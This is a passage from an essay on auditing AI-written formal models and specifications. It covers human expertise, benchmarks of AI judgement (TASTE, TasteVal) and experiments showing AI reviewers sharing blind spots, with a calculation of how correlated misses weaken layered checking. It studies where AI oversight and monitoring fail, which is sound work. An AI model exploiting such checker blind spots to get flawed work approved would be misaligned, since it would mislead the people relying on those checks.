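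Some evidence from programmers supports this view. Developers who used AI to learn a new library did worst on questions about debugging, perhaps because they had run into fewer errors of their own. Osano also cites research by Selden and Selden, who found that undergraduates were poor at judging whether a proof was valid and sometimes relied on its format or use of symbols.

However, the evidence doesn't show that people have to write a whole model before they can check one. Students who practised evaluating AI-written reports found more errors in such a report than students who had written their own. People also made fewer mistakes translating logic into English than translating English into logic. Osano doesn't claim that unaided work is the only way to learn, and leaves open whether people always need to build first or whether that need just reflects how universities have taught mathematics.

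Experience writing formal models isn't enough to prevent errors, either. Experts translated theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand, and AI audits found mistakes in 22% of them. A rule that only people who have written formal models may check them would not have prevented these errors. The rule makes more sense for newcomers, who might otherwise start judging AI work without learning how it goes wrong.

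### The argument that people need to understand only the specification

Others expect the machine to handle the proof while people read only the specification. This would work well for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and familiar, and people could understand what had been proved without being able to write the proof themselves.

The argument is weaker when the specification is long or new, since reading it becomes a large part of the work. It is weakest for world models, because a reviewer of the railway model, for example, has to ask what it leaves out, and answering takes experience of railways that the text doesn't contain. If engineers acquired that experience partly by building such models, delegating the work would leave fewer people able to audit it, even if every proof were perfect. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies will then have a reason to deploy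 work that is cheap to produce and too expensive to check.

### Whether AI can do the checking

If people can't audit these models well, AI systems might do it for them. AI systems are already better than careful people at some of this work. They found errors in the journal theorems, in CLEVER and in AI-written mathematics papers. In each case, once the AI had pointed to a possible error, a person could confirm it, often with a counterexample.

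AI does much less well where no such test exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

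The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing, and most other models were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

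These scores measure agreement with people, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research. The experts' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and part of the later rise came from keeping only the pairs they felt sure about. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort by either the people or the model might change the results.

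Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of 74 such pairs. If those are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A checker that does this could approve a specification that matches the wording of a request without detecting that the request was a bad idea.

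AI does far better at research when it has a measurable result to work with. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design machine-learning experiments, see the results and try again. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents had developed training methods that significantly reduced ten alignment failures that public tests could already measure, such as deception.

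Some faults in a formal model are easy to test for, such as a specification that allows an empty list, so AI can take over much of the search for them. It is harder to test whether a railway model includes every important danger, and that judgement is more like choosing between research proposals. Human experts still seem to have an advantage in judgements of this kind, but it is only a modest one and may not last.

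### Errors that the AI writer and the AI checker share

An AI checker is most useful if it fails on different cases from the AI writer. The audits of the journal theorems and of CLEVER had this advantage because people had written the statements. When AI systems wrote both a specification and the second description meant to test it, nine errors passed because both contained the same misunderstanding.

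Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers share blind spots, using small programs with one planted error each. The reviewers saw the code but no statement of what it should do. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops too early, every time. It did less well on errors that break a profession's rules. It missed the error in a program that estimated interest rates between two known points in all five attempts. Each time it raised a different concern and declared the method correct.

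A further experiment compared four AI reviewers on five programs of this second kind. The table gives the number of attempts, out of five, in which each reviewer found the error:

| What the program does | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigns gas deliveries to a trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
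| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Claude missed the error in all five attempts, and each time gave the wrong times as the official rule. Gemini found the error every time, so a reviewer from another company can help. But all four reviewers missed the error in the diagnosis codes, and asking any of them again would probably not have helped.

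Ready-made tests of the required behaviour caught every error, but whoever wrote them knew where the errors were. Zietsman also chose the errors to test the theory, and two of the four reviewers came from the same family of models. The results show that shared blind spots exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. If two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss

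m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), only 1% of errors get past both. If the correlation is 0.8, 8.2% do, so the second checker adds very little. A person who misses 40% of errors is a much weaker checker, but if the person's misses are unrelated to the first AI's, only 4% of errors get past the two of them. Under the same condition, even a person who caught 18% of errors would add as much as the second AI.

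The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and people's misses are always somewhat correlated with an AI system's because some errors are hard for everyone. People who learn the problem from the AI's explanation lose much of their independence from it. Still, the calculation suggests that human reviewers could remain useful long after AI overtakes them on average, as long as they know something the AI doesn't and form their own view first. For example, no AI checker can enforce a hospital's unpublished policy until somebody who knows the policy writes it down or notices that the specification breaks it.
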